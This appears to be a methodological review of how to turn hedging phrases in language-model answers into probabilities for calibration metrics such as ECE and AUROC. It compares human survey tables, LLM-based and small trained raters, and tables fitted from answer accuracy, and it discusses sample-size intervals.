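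*CAPphrase* (Kucharski, 2026) provides an open dataset from an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people gave percentages for 19 phrases. Their answers varied most for "realistic possibility", Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, although British intelligence analysts officially use the phrase for a 40–50% chance. Nationality and age made little difference. Americans' estimates were about 1.03 times as high as British people's, so most of the disagreement is between individuals rather than between these groups.

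Surveys of isolated phrases may even understate the disagreement. Wallsten and Budescu describe two studies in which people's numbers for most phrases varied more when the phrases appeared in a specific context than when they stood alone, probably because people interpret the context differently as well as the phrase. In ten of the samples in Vogel and colleagues' meta-analysis, people saw phrases in a neutral context, whereas a chatbot's user always sees a hedge attached to a particular claim.

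One reason to use average readings anyway is that they may predict fairly well how readers as a group will act on a hedge, though they are a poor guide to any one reader. In a 1988 experiment that Wallsten and Budescu review, people bid on lotteries whose chances were given either in numbers or in words that they had supplied themselves. They won only 1.2% more and lost 4.7% less with numbers. In a later experiment, one person described the chances to another, who then bid, and average bids were the same for words and numbers.

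The order of phrases also varies less between people than their values do. Vogel and colleagues cite a study in which British, Greek and Malaysian samples ranked 23 phrases in much the same order but gave them considerably different numbers. Dhami and Wallsten (2005) let people use their own vocabularies, which differed greatly, but phrases with the same rank in two people's lists had similar meanings. AUROC should therefore usually change less than ECE when the readers change.

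### Base rates and severity

Readers also take into account how common the event is. Wallsten and colleagues tested this on weather forecasters, who should be unusually consistent because the US National Weather Service fixed the vocabulary for rain forecasts. "Chance", for example, could only mean 30%, 40% or 50%. In medical statements, the forecasters took "chance" to mean 39% on average when it described the likelihood that an ankle twisted in a soccer game was sprained rather than broken, which is common, but 18% when it described severe, life-threatening effects from a flu shot, which are rare.

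The same thing could happen with answers from a language model. "It may be Paris" probably sounds more confident when the question is about the capital of France than when it is about the birthplace of an obscure poet, because readers already find the first answer plausible. A phrase table has the same number for "may" in both cases.

People can read the same word as a higher probability when it describes a more severe outcome. Ulmer and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment in which people read "possible" as more likely when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. One explanation is that people often soften bad news out of politeness, so listeners suspect that the real chance is higher than stated. But the effect may not be universal, since Wallsten and Budescu cite a study in which cancer patients responded similarly to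 verbal descriptions of the risk of death and of illness from a blood transfusion.

Anyone who scores medical answers should therefore be wary of a table made from neutral sentences. The same phrase may need a different value in a statement about a diagnosis or a side effect than in a trivia answer.

### Answers with several markers

When people combine two verbal probabilities, they tend to average them. Wallsten and Budescu review two experiments that measured membership functions for single phrases and for combinations. The results supported averaging, although the kind of average that fit best varied from person to person. They ruled out a theory from fuzzy logic that treated "and" as a strict logical operation, in which a high value cannot make up for a low one.

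Duan and colleagues follow this finding and average the table values of all the markers in an answer. "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" gets (42 + 45) / 2 = 43.5%, which seems reasonable. But averaging fails when one marker changes the meaning of another. "I'm almost certain I'm wrong, but maybe" would get (92 + 45) / 2 = 68.5%, even though it expresses extreme doubt.

Their table allows a rough check because it contains some combinations as well as their parts. "Not certain" (40%) and "could be" (47%) average 43.5%, but "I'm not certain, but it could be" is 56%. "Not sure" and "may" average 46%, but "I'm not sure, but it may be" is 53%. The parts and the combinations partly come from different surveys, so this is not a clean test. Still, a scorer should use the value for the whole phrase where the table has one.

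The averaging experiments mainly bear on how people merge several opinions, such as advice from two experts, and Wallsten and Budescu discuss them in that context. Two hedges from one speaker are a different situation, because the second may repeat the same doubt or correct the first.

### Scales with fixed meanings

Some organizations define phrases themselves instead of asking readers what they mean. Kent's table for intelligence reports was an early example. US intelligence agencies now have an official standard, Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, under which "very unlikely" means 5–20%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses its own scale, on which "very likely" means a probability above 90%.

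Knowing a scale doesn't make people follow it. Fagen-Ulmschneider recounts a study of 23 NATO officers who read sentences such as "It is highly likely that the Soviets will invade Czechoslovakia" and gave the probability they thought each one expressed. The officers knew Kent's scale, but their answers did not match it. Wallsten and Budescu concluded that "meanings cannot be legislated" because the weather forecasters, who had an even stricter rule for "chance", still read the word differently outside their field.

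In its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) summarizes several studies by Budescu and colleagues on how people interpret the IPCC's terms. Readers' numbers matched the official ones poorly, and giving people the conversion table helped only slightly. Readers gave different terms overlapping meanings and sometimes reversed their order. They also took high probabilities to be lower than intended and low ones to be higher.

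Readers understand probability phrases better when the numbers appear next to the words. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested four ways of presenting the ICD 203 guidelines with 924 people. When the range followed the phrase in brackets, as in "X is very unlikely (05–20%)", readers' interpretations matched the official meaning 66% of the time, compared with 32% when they saw no numbers.

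A fixed scale is a poor substitute for a survey when the question is what users understand. Suppose a model says "very likely" in 100 answers and 85 are right. The phrase is exactly calibrated by Duan and colleagues' table, but the model is overconfident by at least 5 points on the IPCC's scale. If its users have never seen the IPCC's scale, the second result doesn't show whether they are misled.

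A fixed scale is the right choice when the model has been told to use it. A developer who includes the IPCC's definitions in the prompt can fairly check whether "very likely" answers are right more than 90% of the time. But the evidence suggests that many readers won't understand the phrase that way unless the numbers appear in the answer.

### How well people's own hedges are calibrated

Researchers scored people's hedges this way long before they scored language models' hedges. In a 1983 study by Zimmer, soldiers answered political science questions and described their confidence in words. Zimmer concluded that people were less overconfident when they expressed their confidence in words than when they used numbers.

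Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick tested that idea more carefully in 1993, in an experiment that Wallsten and Budescu summarize. They gave people factual statements about geography, demography and history, half of them true and half false. People stated their confidence in numbers in one session and in words in another. Each person chose their own vocabulary and then provided a membership function for every phrase in it. The researchers could therefore compare a phrase with the facts using what it meant to the person who said it, rather than an average from other people.

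When the researchers left out the middle category, people were overconfident in both formats, and somewhat more so in words. People used the middle category more often with numbers than with words. Wallsten and Budescu suggest that "50%" is a convenient answer for someone with only a vague opinion, since nobody can call it wrong. If so, leaving out those answers would make people look less overconfident in numbers than they are. Across the studies Wallsten and Budescu review, neither format was consistently more accurate.

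This design avoids a problem with phrase tables, which is that speakers and listeners don't assign the same values to a phrase. Wallsten and Budescu cite two studies in which listeners placed phrases closer to 50% than the speakers intended. Suppose a speaker uses "very likely" to mean 90%, listeners take it to mean 80%, and the speaker's "very likely" claims are true 80% of the time. The speaker is overconfident by their own definition, but listeners are not misled. A table made from readers' answers can measure only whether listeners get the right impression.

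### Choosing and testing a table

For short factual answers from a chatbot, Duan and colleagues' table is the most practical starting point because it covers the most phrases. Scorers should check how many ratings are behind each phrase they use and treat values with only 27 or 96 ratings as rough. For the 35 phrases that Vogel and colleagues cover, their averages are a better choice because the method used to calculate them is clear. The medical review suits health questions, and Kucharski's dataset is useful for scorers who need individual answers, which the pooled tables do not provide.

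None of the three tables above has a value for a plain statement. Kucharski's quiz comes closest, with the phrase "will happen", but a prediction may sound different from a statement of fact. If most answers are plain statements, the ECE will depend largely on the number the scorer chooses for them.

A new survey is worth running in that case, or when the common phrases are missing from the tables, or when the answers concern serious risks or are not in English. It should show readers each question with the whole answer and ask, "What is the chance that this answer is correct?" Obscure or invented facts work best, because readers who might know the answer will judge the fact rather than the wording.

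Some of Kucharski's precautions are easy to copy. He put the phrases in a random order for each person, which matters because phrases that appeared later got slightly higher numbers. He also repeated one comparison to see whether people contradicted themselves. Finally, he removed answers more than four standard deviations from a phrase's average, which would exclude an answer from someone who had misread "highly unlikely" as "highly likely".

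The number of readers needed depends on how much they disagree. The standard error of the average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of readers. If readers' numbers for a phrase have a standard deviation of 20 points, 25 readers give a standard error of 4 points, and 100 readers give 2. Adding readers makes the average more precise but does not reduce the disagreement among them.

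Whichever table the scorer chooses, they should repeat the analysis with another one, because small differences can change the result. Suppose one model always says "I believe" and is right 74% of the time, while another always says "probably" and is right 65% of the time:

| | Value of "believe" | First model's ECE | Value of "probably" | Second model's ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | 67% | 0.07 | 68% | 0.03 |
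| Fagen-Ulmschneider | 75% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.05 |

Which model is better calibrated depends on which table is used. The closest entries are "probable" in the first table and "we believe" in the second. The tables also rank the two phrases differently by strength, so the choice of table could change the AUROC of a model that uses both. A fair report would state that the data do not show which model is better.

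Another test is to work out how far a phrase's value would have to move to reverse the conclusion. If 55% of a model's "probably" answers are right, the phrase overstates their accuracy if its value is anything above 55%. Duan and colleagues' value is 68%, Fagen-Ulmschneider's is 70% and Kent's is 75%. The lower quartile of Fagen-Ulmschneider's answers is 60%, so the conclusion holds for at least three-quarters of those readers. But if half of a model's "possible" answers are right, no table can show whether the word is overconfident or underconfident for readers in general, because readers disagree too widely about what it means.

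## Using a model to rate how confident an answer sounds

A phrase table works only when the answer contains a phrase on the list. Models also write "if memory serves", "I have a vague notion that" and "my recollection is unclear, but", and no list will cover every such phrase. A table also gives the wrong confidence value for some combinations of markers, and usually has no entry for a plain statement.

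Many researchers give the whole answer to a language model and ask it how confident the wording sounds. This works on any text, but the model's ratings have errors, and a scorer has to know how large they are and whether the ratings tend to be too high or too low.

### The decisiveness prompt

Several later studies reuse or adapt a prompt from *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) by Yona, Aharoni and Geva. It measures "perceived decisiveness", which is perceived confidence applied to one claim at a time:

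$$\mathrm{dec}(A)=\Pr[A\text{ is true}\mid R,Q]$$

Here *A* is a claim, *R* is the response that contains it, and *Q* is the question. The probability is how likely a reader would think the claim is to be true after seeing only the question and the response.

The prompt instructs the rater to extract each claim from an answer and give it a score from 0 to 1, with special attention to hedges. Four examples show how. They all concern the episode of the TV series *Criminal Minds* in which a character becomes a profiler:

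| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| "I think" it's season 6, episode 2 | 0.8 |
| It's either the first or the second episode of season 6 | 0.5 for each episode |
| "I'm not really sure about this, but I think" it "may be" episode 2 | 0.6 |
| "I don't know which episode you're referring to" | 1.0, with no claim extracted |

The either/or answer contains no hedge at all, so a phrase table would treat it as a plain statement. The prompt handles it sensibly.

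The other scores are more doubtful. Duan and colleagues' table gives "I think it's" 0.63, well below the example's 0.8, and "I'm not sure, but it may be" 0.53, below the 0.6 for an answer with three hedges. A rater that follows these examples will probably rate hedged answers as more confident than human readers would, and so make the model under test look more overconfident than it is.

The score of 1.0 for a refusal did not affect the original study's results, because Yona and colleagues excluded refusals. Anyone who reuses the prompt also needs to exclude them.

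To check the ratings, they took 100 model answers, rewrote each to include a phrase such as "highly likely", and had Google's Gemini Ultra score how confident each one sounded. The average score for each phrase generally agreed with the range people gave in Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey.

The original setup did much worse in a later test. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, rewrote 300 answers in the same way and compared each answer's score with the survey's average for its phrase. With the original setup, the correlation was only 0.21 and the rank correlation was 0.06. A revised prompt with a newer model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, raised these to 0.67 and 0.64, and did about as well on 800 longer texts that people had rated (0.68 and 0.66).

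The two checks may not conflict as much as they seem to. Averaging the scores of answers that contain "highly likely" cancels out much of the scatter, so the average can look right even when individual scores are unreliable. The answer-by-answer check is more relevant because ECE and AUROC both use individual scores.

Putting human readings in the prompt can also keep a rater close to them. Yeh and colleagues give the rater a list of phrases with the average and spread of people's ratings, and tell it to ignore what it knows about the subject and to score plain statements close to 100. Their rule for refusals is harder to apply, because a firm statement that there isn't enough information should score near 100, but an "abstention" should score near 0.

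### Training a small rater

Tao and colleagues instead trained a rater on human judgments. They took 200 SimpleQA questions with their correct answers and had each of four models (GPT-5, Grok 3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) write every answer in 50 ways, ten at each of five levels from "high confidence" to a refusal. They then drew 10,000 of the resulting 40,000 sentences at random.

Five workers rated each sentence on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, scoring how confident it sounded on a scale from 0 to 100. The instructions gave sample ratings of 100 for "There's no doubt", 60 for "I believe", 30 for "It might have been" and 0 for a refusal. These samples probably made the workers agree with each other more than ordinary readers would.

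The team then filtered the 50,000 ratings in three steps:

1. They identified reliable workers, meaning those who consistently gave refusals a 0 as instructed.
2. For each of the five levels, they calculated the average and standard deviation of the reliable workers' ratings, and discarded every rating from any worker that was more than one standard deviation from that average.
3. They kept a sentence for the test set only if at least three of its five ratings remained.

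Only 12,762 ratings remained after the second step, and 1,622 sentences remained after the third. Of these sentences, 988 came from the "moderate" level, 64 from "high" and 11 from the refusals.

The rater is DistilRoBERTa, a small model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, plus a layer that converts those numbers into a score. Tao and colleagues trained one version on the confidence level each sentence was written to express, and another on human ratings of sentences left out of the test set. They compared both with larger models given either the decisiveness prompt or a one-sentence request to score the answer's tone.

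They report the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the rater's score and the average human rating. Its square root is easier to interpret because it is in points on the 0–100 scale:

| Rater | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on human ratings | 50.7 | 7 points |
| Small model trained on the intended levels | 85.2 | 9 points |
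| GPT-5, short prompt | 183.2 | 13.5 points |
| GPT-5-mini, short prompt | 191.9 | 14 points |
| GPT-5, decisiveness prompt | 278.4 | 17 points |
| GPT-5-nano, short prompt | 300.4 | 17 points |
| GPT-5-mini, decisiveness prompt | 385.4 | 20 points |

The small model is also much faster and cheaper. It rated a set of SimpleQA answers in about a second on a local machine, while GPT-5 with the decisiveness prompt took more than ten minutes and cost about $3.

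An error of 17 points can be judged against the error of a rater that ignores the text. If people's average ratings for the five levels were exactly 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0, the values that Tao and colleagues used in training, a rater that gave every sentence a 65 would have a mean squared error of about 326, or a root-mean-square error of about 18 points. This error is so low because most of the test sentences are "moderate". By this rough standard, GPT-5-nano barely beats a constant guess, and GPT-5-mini with the decisiveness prompt does worse.

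Refusals may explain much of the decisiveness prompt's poor result. If GPT-5 followed the prompt and gave all 11 refusals a score of 100 while people gave them 0, those sentences alone would add 11 × 10,000 / 1,622 ≈ 68 to the mean squared error, compared with a gap of 95 between GPT-5's two results.

### What the filter removed

The 7-point error understates how far the trained rater's scores are from a real reader's. The filter kept only ratings near the average, so the remaining ratings for each test sentence nearly agree. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that people could reasonably give "I believe the answer is apple" either 30% or 70%. A trained rater that gives 50% would match the average of two such readers but differ from each by 20 points.

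The share of ratings that the filter kept is also surprisingly low. If all the workers' ratings had followed the same bell curve as the reliable workers' ratings, about 68% would have been within one standard deviation of the average, instead of 26%. Many of the other workers may have been careless, but some may have read the sentences differently, and the filter can't separate the two groups.

The filter also favors the trained rater over the prompted ones. It compared each rating with the average for the sentence's intended level, so it would tend to remove a "moderate" sentence that most people found weak. A rater can therefore do well on this test by learning to recognize the level a sentence was written for. The small model had trained on sentences from the same four writers, while GPT-5 received only a short instruction. The difference between them could be smaller on ordinary chatbot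 answers.

Plain statements need a separate check. One of the published examples, "The first meeting between Luce and Graham happened in South Carolina", has five ratings averaging 78, but a model using Yeh and colleagues' prompt would rate it close to 100. For an overconfident model that rarely hedges, scoring plain statements close to 100 instead of around 78 could by itself change the ECE by about 20 points.

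### Whether models read hedges as people do

*Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) found that words like "maybe" had very little influence on older models such as GPT-2 until the researchers trained the models to interpret such words.

Larger models are much better at judging how confident a sentence sounds. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave 94 people and ten models sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable the speaker thought the claim was. They used 14 phrases and 60 claims that nobody could check, so that the answers would reflect the phrase and not knowledge of the facts.

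Each model's error on a phrase was the difference between its average answer and the average for all the people. Gemini's error averaged 4.1 points and GPT-4's 4.6, compared with 8.9 for individual people. Seven of the ten models were closer to the group average than a typical person was. But OLMo (7B) and Gemma (2B) were off by more than 20 points, not much better than the roughly 25 points expected from random answers.

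The models' answers also varied less than people's, so they can be close to the average reader's answer and still understate how much readers disagree.

In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) reached a less favorable conclusion. They put 17 phrases into short sentences such as "They will probably launch before us", asked models for the probability of the event, and compared the answers with those people gave in Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 phrases and GPT-4 on 12. Both models matched people well on "almost certain" and "about even" but less well on phrases in between.

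The study appeared in the journal *npj Complexity* in 2026. *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*, Ballon's report for the University of Southern California, puts the number of significant differences at 13 of 17. *'Probably' doesn't mean the same thing to your AI* (Kejriwal, 2026) illustrates the gap with "likely", which might mean 80% to a model and 65% to a reader. If a model's "likely" answers are right 65% of the time, its wording is calibrated for those readers, but a rater model that reads "likely" as 80% would make it look overconfident by 15 points.

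The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Belem and colleagues measured the size of the differences, while Tang and colleagues counted how many were statistically detectable, and even a small difference can be detectable. The questions also differed. Belem and colleagues asked what the speaker believed, but Tang and colleagues asked "with what probability do you think" the event would happen, so the model could add its own view of the event. Tang and colleagues also took their human answers from a survey about the phrases, not from people reading the sentences given to the model.

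The language of the prompt can affect the ratings more than the choice of model. When Tang and colleagues translated the sentences into Chinese, GPT-4's typical value for "we doubt" moved by 40 points and GPT-3.5's by 65. A rater that works in English should be checked again before it scores answers in another language.

Newer models also give these phrases higher probabilities than people do, but by a smaller margin. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, for the probability that each of 11 phrases expresses. On average, the models ranked the phrases in the same order as people do but gave most of them higher values. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51% for models and 37% for people. That gap depends on the survey, since Duan and colleagues' table puts "possible" at 46%.

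They also tested whether each model is consistent. They gave it a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked separately what number the phrase meant. GPT-5.5's answer was within 4.5 points of the original number on average. GPT-5.4-nano and three small open models missed by more than 26 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time. Some small models therefore can't rate confidence well without further training, although they are appealing as raters because they cost less.

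Asking a rater to explain its score made most models' scores steadier, but it did not remove the upward tilt and sometimes caused new mistakes. When Petridis and colleagues asked for reasons, gpt-oss-20b sometimes rated the chance that anyone would type the prompt itself, and so gave "almost certain" a probability of 1%.

### When the rater knows the answer

A rater should give "It's probably Lima" and "It's probably Quito" the same confidence score, whichever city is correct. Belem and colleagues tested whether models do this, using 60 easy trivia statements, some true and some false. The six models that agreed best with people rated the same phrases an average of 7 points lower when the claim was false. People showed a much smaller difference. For "possible", the models' gap was 49.5 points.

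The effect also appeared in a second test with 400 statements from school science questions. Nine of the ten models rated false claims significantly lower, by 6 to 17 points.

This is worse than ordinary rating error because it makes a model's hedges look more informative than they are. Suppose a model begins every answer with "It's probably" and gets half of them right. Its wording doesn't indicate which answers are right, so its AUROC should be 0.5. But if the rater gives 72 to every right answer and 65 to every wrong one, the AUROC is 1. If the scores also vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the AUROC is still about 0.69.

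The risk is greatest when the rater has more knowledge than the model under test, as it usually does. Instructions may not prevent it, because Belem and colleagues explicitly asked for the speaker's belief and the models' own beliefs still affected the ratings. The decisiveness prompt could increase the risk because it includes the words "how likely you think this assertion is to be true", although it also tells the rater to judge only from the answer.

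A small trained rater like the one from Tao and colleagues probably has less of this problem because it stores fewer facts, but that needs testing too. A simple precaution is to replace the answer with a placeholder before rating, so that the rater receives "It's probably [city]".

### Choosing a word for a number

A model that reads hedges correctly may still choose the wrong ones. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) gave each of nine models 100 simulated estimates of the same risk, such as the chance of a flood, and asked it to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. Estimates that all fall between 68% and 72% suggest a more certain prediction than estimates spread from 50% to 90%.

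The "calibration" in their title refers to a score for whether a model uses stronger phrases for higher numbers, with a penalty for leaving some phrases unused. The score does not depend on the accuracy of any answers, and a model could score well while calling a 55% chance "very likely", as long as it kept the phrases in order.

GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for likelihood but 0.37 for certainty, and no model scored above 0.40 for certainty. The low certainty scores depend partly on how certainty is defined. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues measured it by the variance of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. In a separate comparison with published meanings of the likelihood phrases, GPT-5.4 was off by about 8 points on average, and most of the other models were off by 24 to 41.

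These results are weak evidence of how well a model would rate someone else's hedges. They matter more for building test sets like Tao and colleagues', in which models write sentences at a requested level of confidence. A strong model can probably keep the levels in order, but only human ratings can show what numerical confidence each sentence conveys.

### A short validation protocol

Three tests cover the main ways a rater can fail:

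1. **Claims nobody can check.** Put the phrases that the tested model actually uses into sentences such as "It's likely that her flight will land around 6pm", and include some plain statements. Give people and the rater the same instructions. Report the typical error and also the average error with its sign, because a rater that is 10 points too high on every sentence will distort the results more than one whose errors cancel out.
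2. **The same phrase on true and false claims.** Choose facts that the rater is sure to know, and write a true and a false version of each sentence with identical wording otherwise. The AUROC of the ratings for telling true from false should be close to 0.5. If it is clearly higher, hide the answers behind placeholders and repeat the test.
3. **A human-rated sample of real answers.** Take about 200 answers from the models under test, with extra hedged answers if hedges are rare, and have about 25 people rate each one. Exclude people who fail attention checks, but keep ratings that merely differ from the average. Compare the rater's error with that of a constant guess, and with how far one person's rating typically is from the average of the others.

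Evaluators should remove refusals before all three tests. They should also record the exact prompt and model version, because a provider can retire a commercial rater. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) had to replace Gemini 2.0 Flash, the rater in *MetaFaith*, because Google was retiring it. The paper compared the replacement, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with human ratings before using it to score answers.

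## Taking the numbers from how often the answers are right

Surveys and rater models both estimate how confident an answer sounds to a reader. Marker accuracy is the share of a model's answers that are correct among those containing a given marker. Calculating it requires only graded answers, not readers' judgments. It can therefore be calculated for phrases that no survey has covered, such as "if memory serves", and for plain statements, which the scorer treats like any other marker.

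### Fitting the table and testing it

The procedure has three steps:

1. Divide the questions at random into two parts. Keep near-duplicates, and questions about the same passage, in the same part.
2. In the first part, count the answers that contain each marker and the number of those that are right. The share is the marker's value.
3. Use these values as the phrase table for the second part, and compute ECE and AUROC there.

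Here is an invented example with 500 questions in each part:

| Marker | First part: right / used | Value | Second part: right / used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 240 / 300 | 80% | 234 / 300 | 78% |
| "Probably" | 60 / 100 | 60% | 62 / 100 | 62% |
| "I think" | 45 / 90 | 50% | 54 / 90 | 60% |
| "Not sure" | 3 / 10 | 30% | 5 / 10 | 50% |

The gaps in the second part are 2, 2, 10 and 20 points. Weighted by the number of answers, they give an ECE of 0.038. The AUROC is 0.61, so the markers carry some information about which answers are right.

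If there are few questions, the scorer can divide them into five parts, fit the table on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. A marker that appears only in the test set needs a fallback, such as its value in a survey or the model's overall accuracy.

### Survey values against fitted values

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, made an early comparison of the two kinds of table. They asked five chatbots to answer a question and then describe how likely the answer was to be right, using a phrase from a fixed list that ran from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". They converted the phrases to numbers in two ways, once with Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey and once with each phrase's accuracy on four-fifths of the questions. The questions came from TriviaQA (trivia), SciQ (school science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).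 Each cell below gives the ECE with survey values, then with fitted values:

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.062, 0.058 | 0.166, 0.064 | 0.306, 0.125 |
| GPT-4 | 0.051, 0.056 | 0.148, 0.028 | 0.241, 0.082 |
| Claude 1 | 0.053, 0.074 | 0.253, 0.089 | 0.443, 0.139 |
| Claude 2 | 0.085, 0.060 | 0.238, 0.049 | 0.381, 0.099 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.179, 0.077 | 0.071, 0.019 | 0.376, 0.047 |

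Fitting cut the error by more than half for every model on SciQ and TruthfulQA. On TriviaQA, where the survey values already worked well for most models, it slightly increased the error for GPT-4 and Claude 1.

Fitting the values to the data did not help rank the answers. Tian and colleagues measured ranking by a model's accuracy on only the questions it is most confident about, averaged over every possible cutoff. The fitted values scored lower than the survey values in 13 of the 15 cases, though usually by very little. So the survey's numbers were often too high for these models, but its order of phrases was about as good as the order the data produced.

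Tian and colleagues also tried adjusting all the survey values together with one fitted number, a method called temperature scaling. On SciQ, this brought GPT-4's error down to 0.024, slightly better than fitting a separate value for each phrase. On TruthfulQA, the error was 0.151, compared with 0.082 when each phrase had its own fitted value.

### Whether the values carry over to other questions

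A fitted table would be most useful if a developer could build it once and apply it to any question. Liu and colleagues tested this with seven models on seven datasets covering general knowledge, common sense, math, medicine and law. They instructed each model to give its answer followed by exactly one epistemic marker. The model then extracted the markers from its own answers, with GPT-4o-mini as a backup. They fitted a table on each dataset's training questions and applied it to the test questions of that dataset and of the other six.

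For comparison, they also asked the models to state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100. The first three columns of results are average ECEs in percentage points. The last is the average correlation between a model's ranking of markers on one dataset and on another, where 1 is the same order and 0 is no relation:

| Model | Same dataset | Other datasets | Stated percentages | Ranking correlation |
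|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.6 | 11.8 | 7.6 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.7 | 17.2 | 12.8 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.8 | 10.4 | 8.9 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.7 | 20.4 | 18.0 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 | 23.6 | 21.8 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.1 | 16.0 | 22.7 | 0.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.6 | 24.8 | 24.5 | 0.11 |
| Average | 8.2 | 17.7 | 16.6 | 0.21 |

The error more than doubles on average when a table fitted on one dataset is used on another. Liu and colleagues conclude that markers are fairly stable within a dataset but unreliable outside it. They say that within a dataset the fitted tables always have a lower error than stated percentages, but their own figures show one exception, GPT-4o, whose stated percentages had the lower error.

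The comparison also favors the tables, because each was built from thousands of graded answers from the same dataset, while the percentages came straight from the model. A fair test would first correct the percentages using the same training questions.

The datasets differ mostly in difficulty. The average correlation between a marker's accuracy and the model's overall accuracy on the dataset was 0.76. Like the model's other answers, those marked "fairly certain" are right more often on easy datasets than on hard ones.

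A well-calibrated speaker would keep the value of each phrase steady across easy and hard questions by changing how often they use it. Suppose someone's "certainly" answers are right 95% of the time and their "probably" answers 70% of the time. On an easy quiz of 100 questions, they say "certainly" for 80 answers and "probably" for the rest, and get 90 right. On a hard quiz of the same length, they say "certainly" for only 20 and get 75 right. Their overall accuracy falls by 15 points, but the value of each phrase stays the same. The models in this study didn't adjust their wording enough to keep the values steady.

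Part of the shift comes from the format of the questions, though. Three of the seven datasets have yes-or-no questions, including the math set, GSM8K, which Liu and colleagues rewrote in the form "is the answer 1080 its correct answer?" The other four are multiple choice. A model that says "I'm guessing" only when it is guessing blindly will be right half the time on yes-or-no questions and 20–25% of the time on questions with four or five options, so its marker accuracy would change across datasets even though it always used the phrase correctly.

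The yes-or-no format also weakens another of their criticisms. They found markers with an accuracy below 10% in only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and dataset, and call this a significant failure to express uncertainty. But a model that is right less than 10% of the time on yes-or-no questions would do far better by giving the opposite answer. Accuracy that low is to be expected only on open questions, where a guess is nearly always wrong.

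The low ranking correlation is harder to explain away. If "probably" beats "possibly" on one dataset and loses to it on the next, no single adjustment for difficulty can repair the table. Two math datasets that differ in difficulty, GSM8K and MATH-500, gave correlations of 0.38 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.26 for Mistral 7B. Liu and colleagues present these as low, but both are more than double the same model's average across the main datasets. So a table may carry over somewhat better within a subject than between subjects, although two models are thin evidence for that. (Liu and Cohan ran a parallel study with internal confidence in place of accuracy.)

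Across the seven models, the more accurate a model was overall, the less its markers' accuracy varied between datasets (a correlation of −0.88). Some of this is arithmetic, because a model that gets 90% of answers right has less room to vary than one that gets 60%, and the measure divides the variation by the average.

### How many uses a marker needs

Liu and colleagues included a marker in their ranking analysis once it had appeared ten times in a dataset. Ten answers are too few to estimate accuracy precisely. If seven are right, the marker's value is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 89%.

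That range is a Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p̂* is the share of answers that are right, *n* is the number of answers, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The more familiar formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives 42% to 98% for the same data. It fails when all ten answers are right, because the standard error is zero and the interval is a single point at 100%, while the Wilson interval is 72% to 100%.

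Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such formulas on simulated evaluations where they knew the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the familiar 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also uses the Wilson interval for answers that are either right or wrong.

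For a marker with 70% of its answers right, the interval shrinks slowly:

| Uses | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | 40–89% |
| 50 | 56–81% |
| 100 | 60–78% |
| 200 | 63–76% |
| 400 | 65–74% |

Liu and colleagues give margins of error of about 23 points for a marker used 10 times, 10 points for 50 uses and 5 points for 200. Those margins fit a marker whose answers are right about 84% of the time. If the answers are right half the time, the usual formula gives 31, 14 and 7 points.

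Small samples also make equally accurate phrases look different. Suppose a model uses 20 phrases ten times each, and all have a true accuracy of 70%. In the fitted table, the lowest phrase will usually get 40% or 50% and the highest 90% or 100%. A reader could easily come up with an explanation for why the model treats the phrases so differently, when the differences are due to chance.

Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with thresholds of 50 and 100 uses. The average ranking correlation stayed low, at 0.23 and 0.21, so random error in the rare markers can't fully explain the unstable order. But the spread of values within a dataset fell from about 20% of the average to 12%. The common markers are therefore closer together in accuracy than the main results suggest, and when phrases are that close, even 100 uses of each may be too few to rank them correctly.

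They set no threshold for their ECE figures, because they wanted a value for nearly every marker in the test set. Tian and colleagues also accepted a fitted value after a single use. A phrase that appears once gets a value of either 0% or 100%, which is almost certainly wrong.

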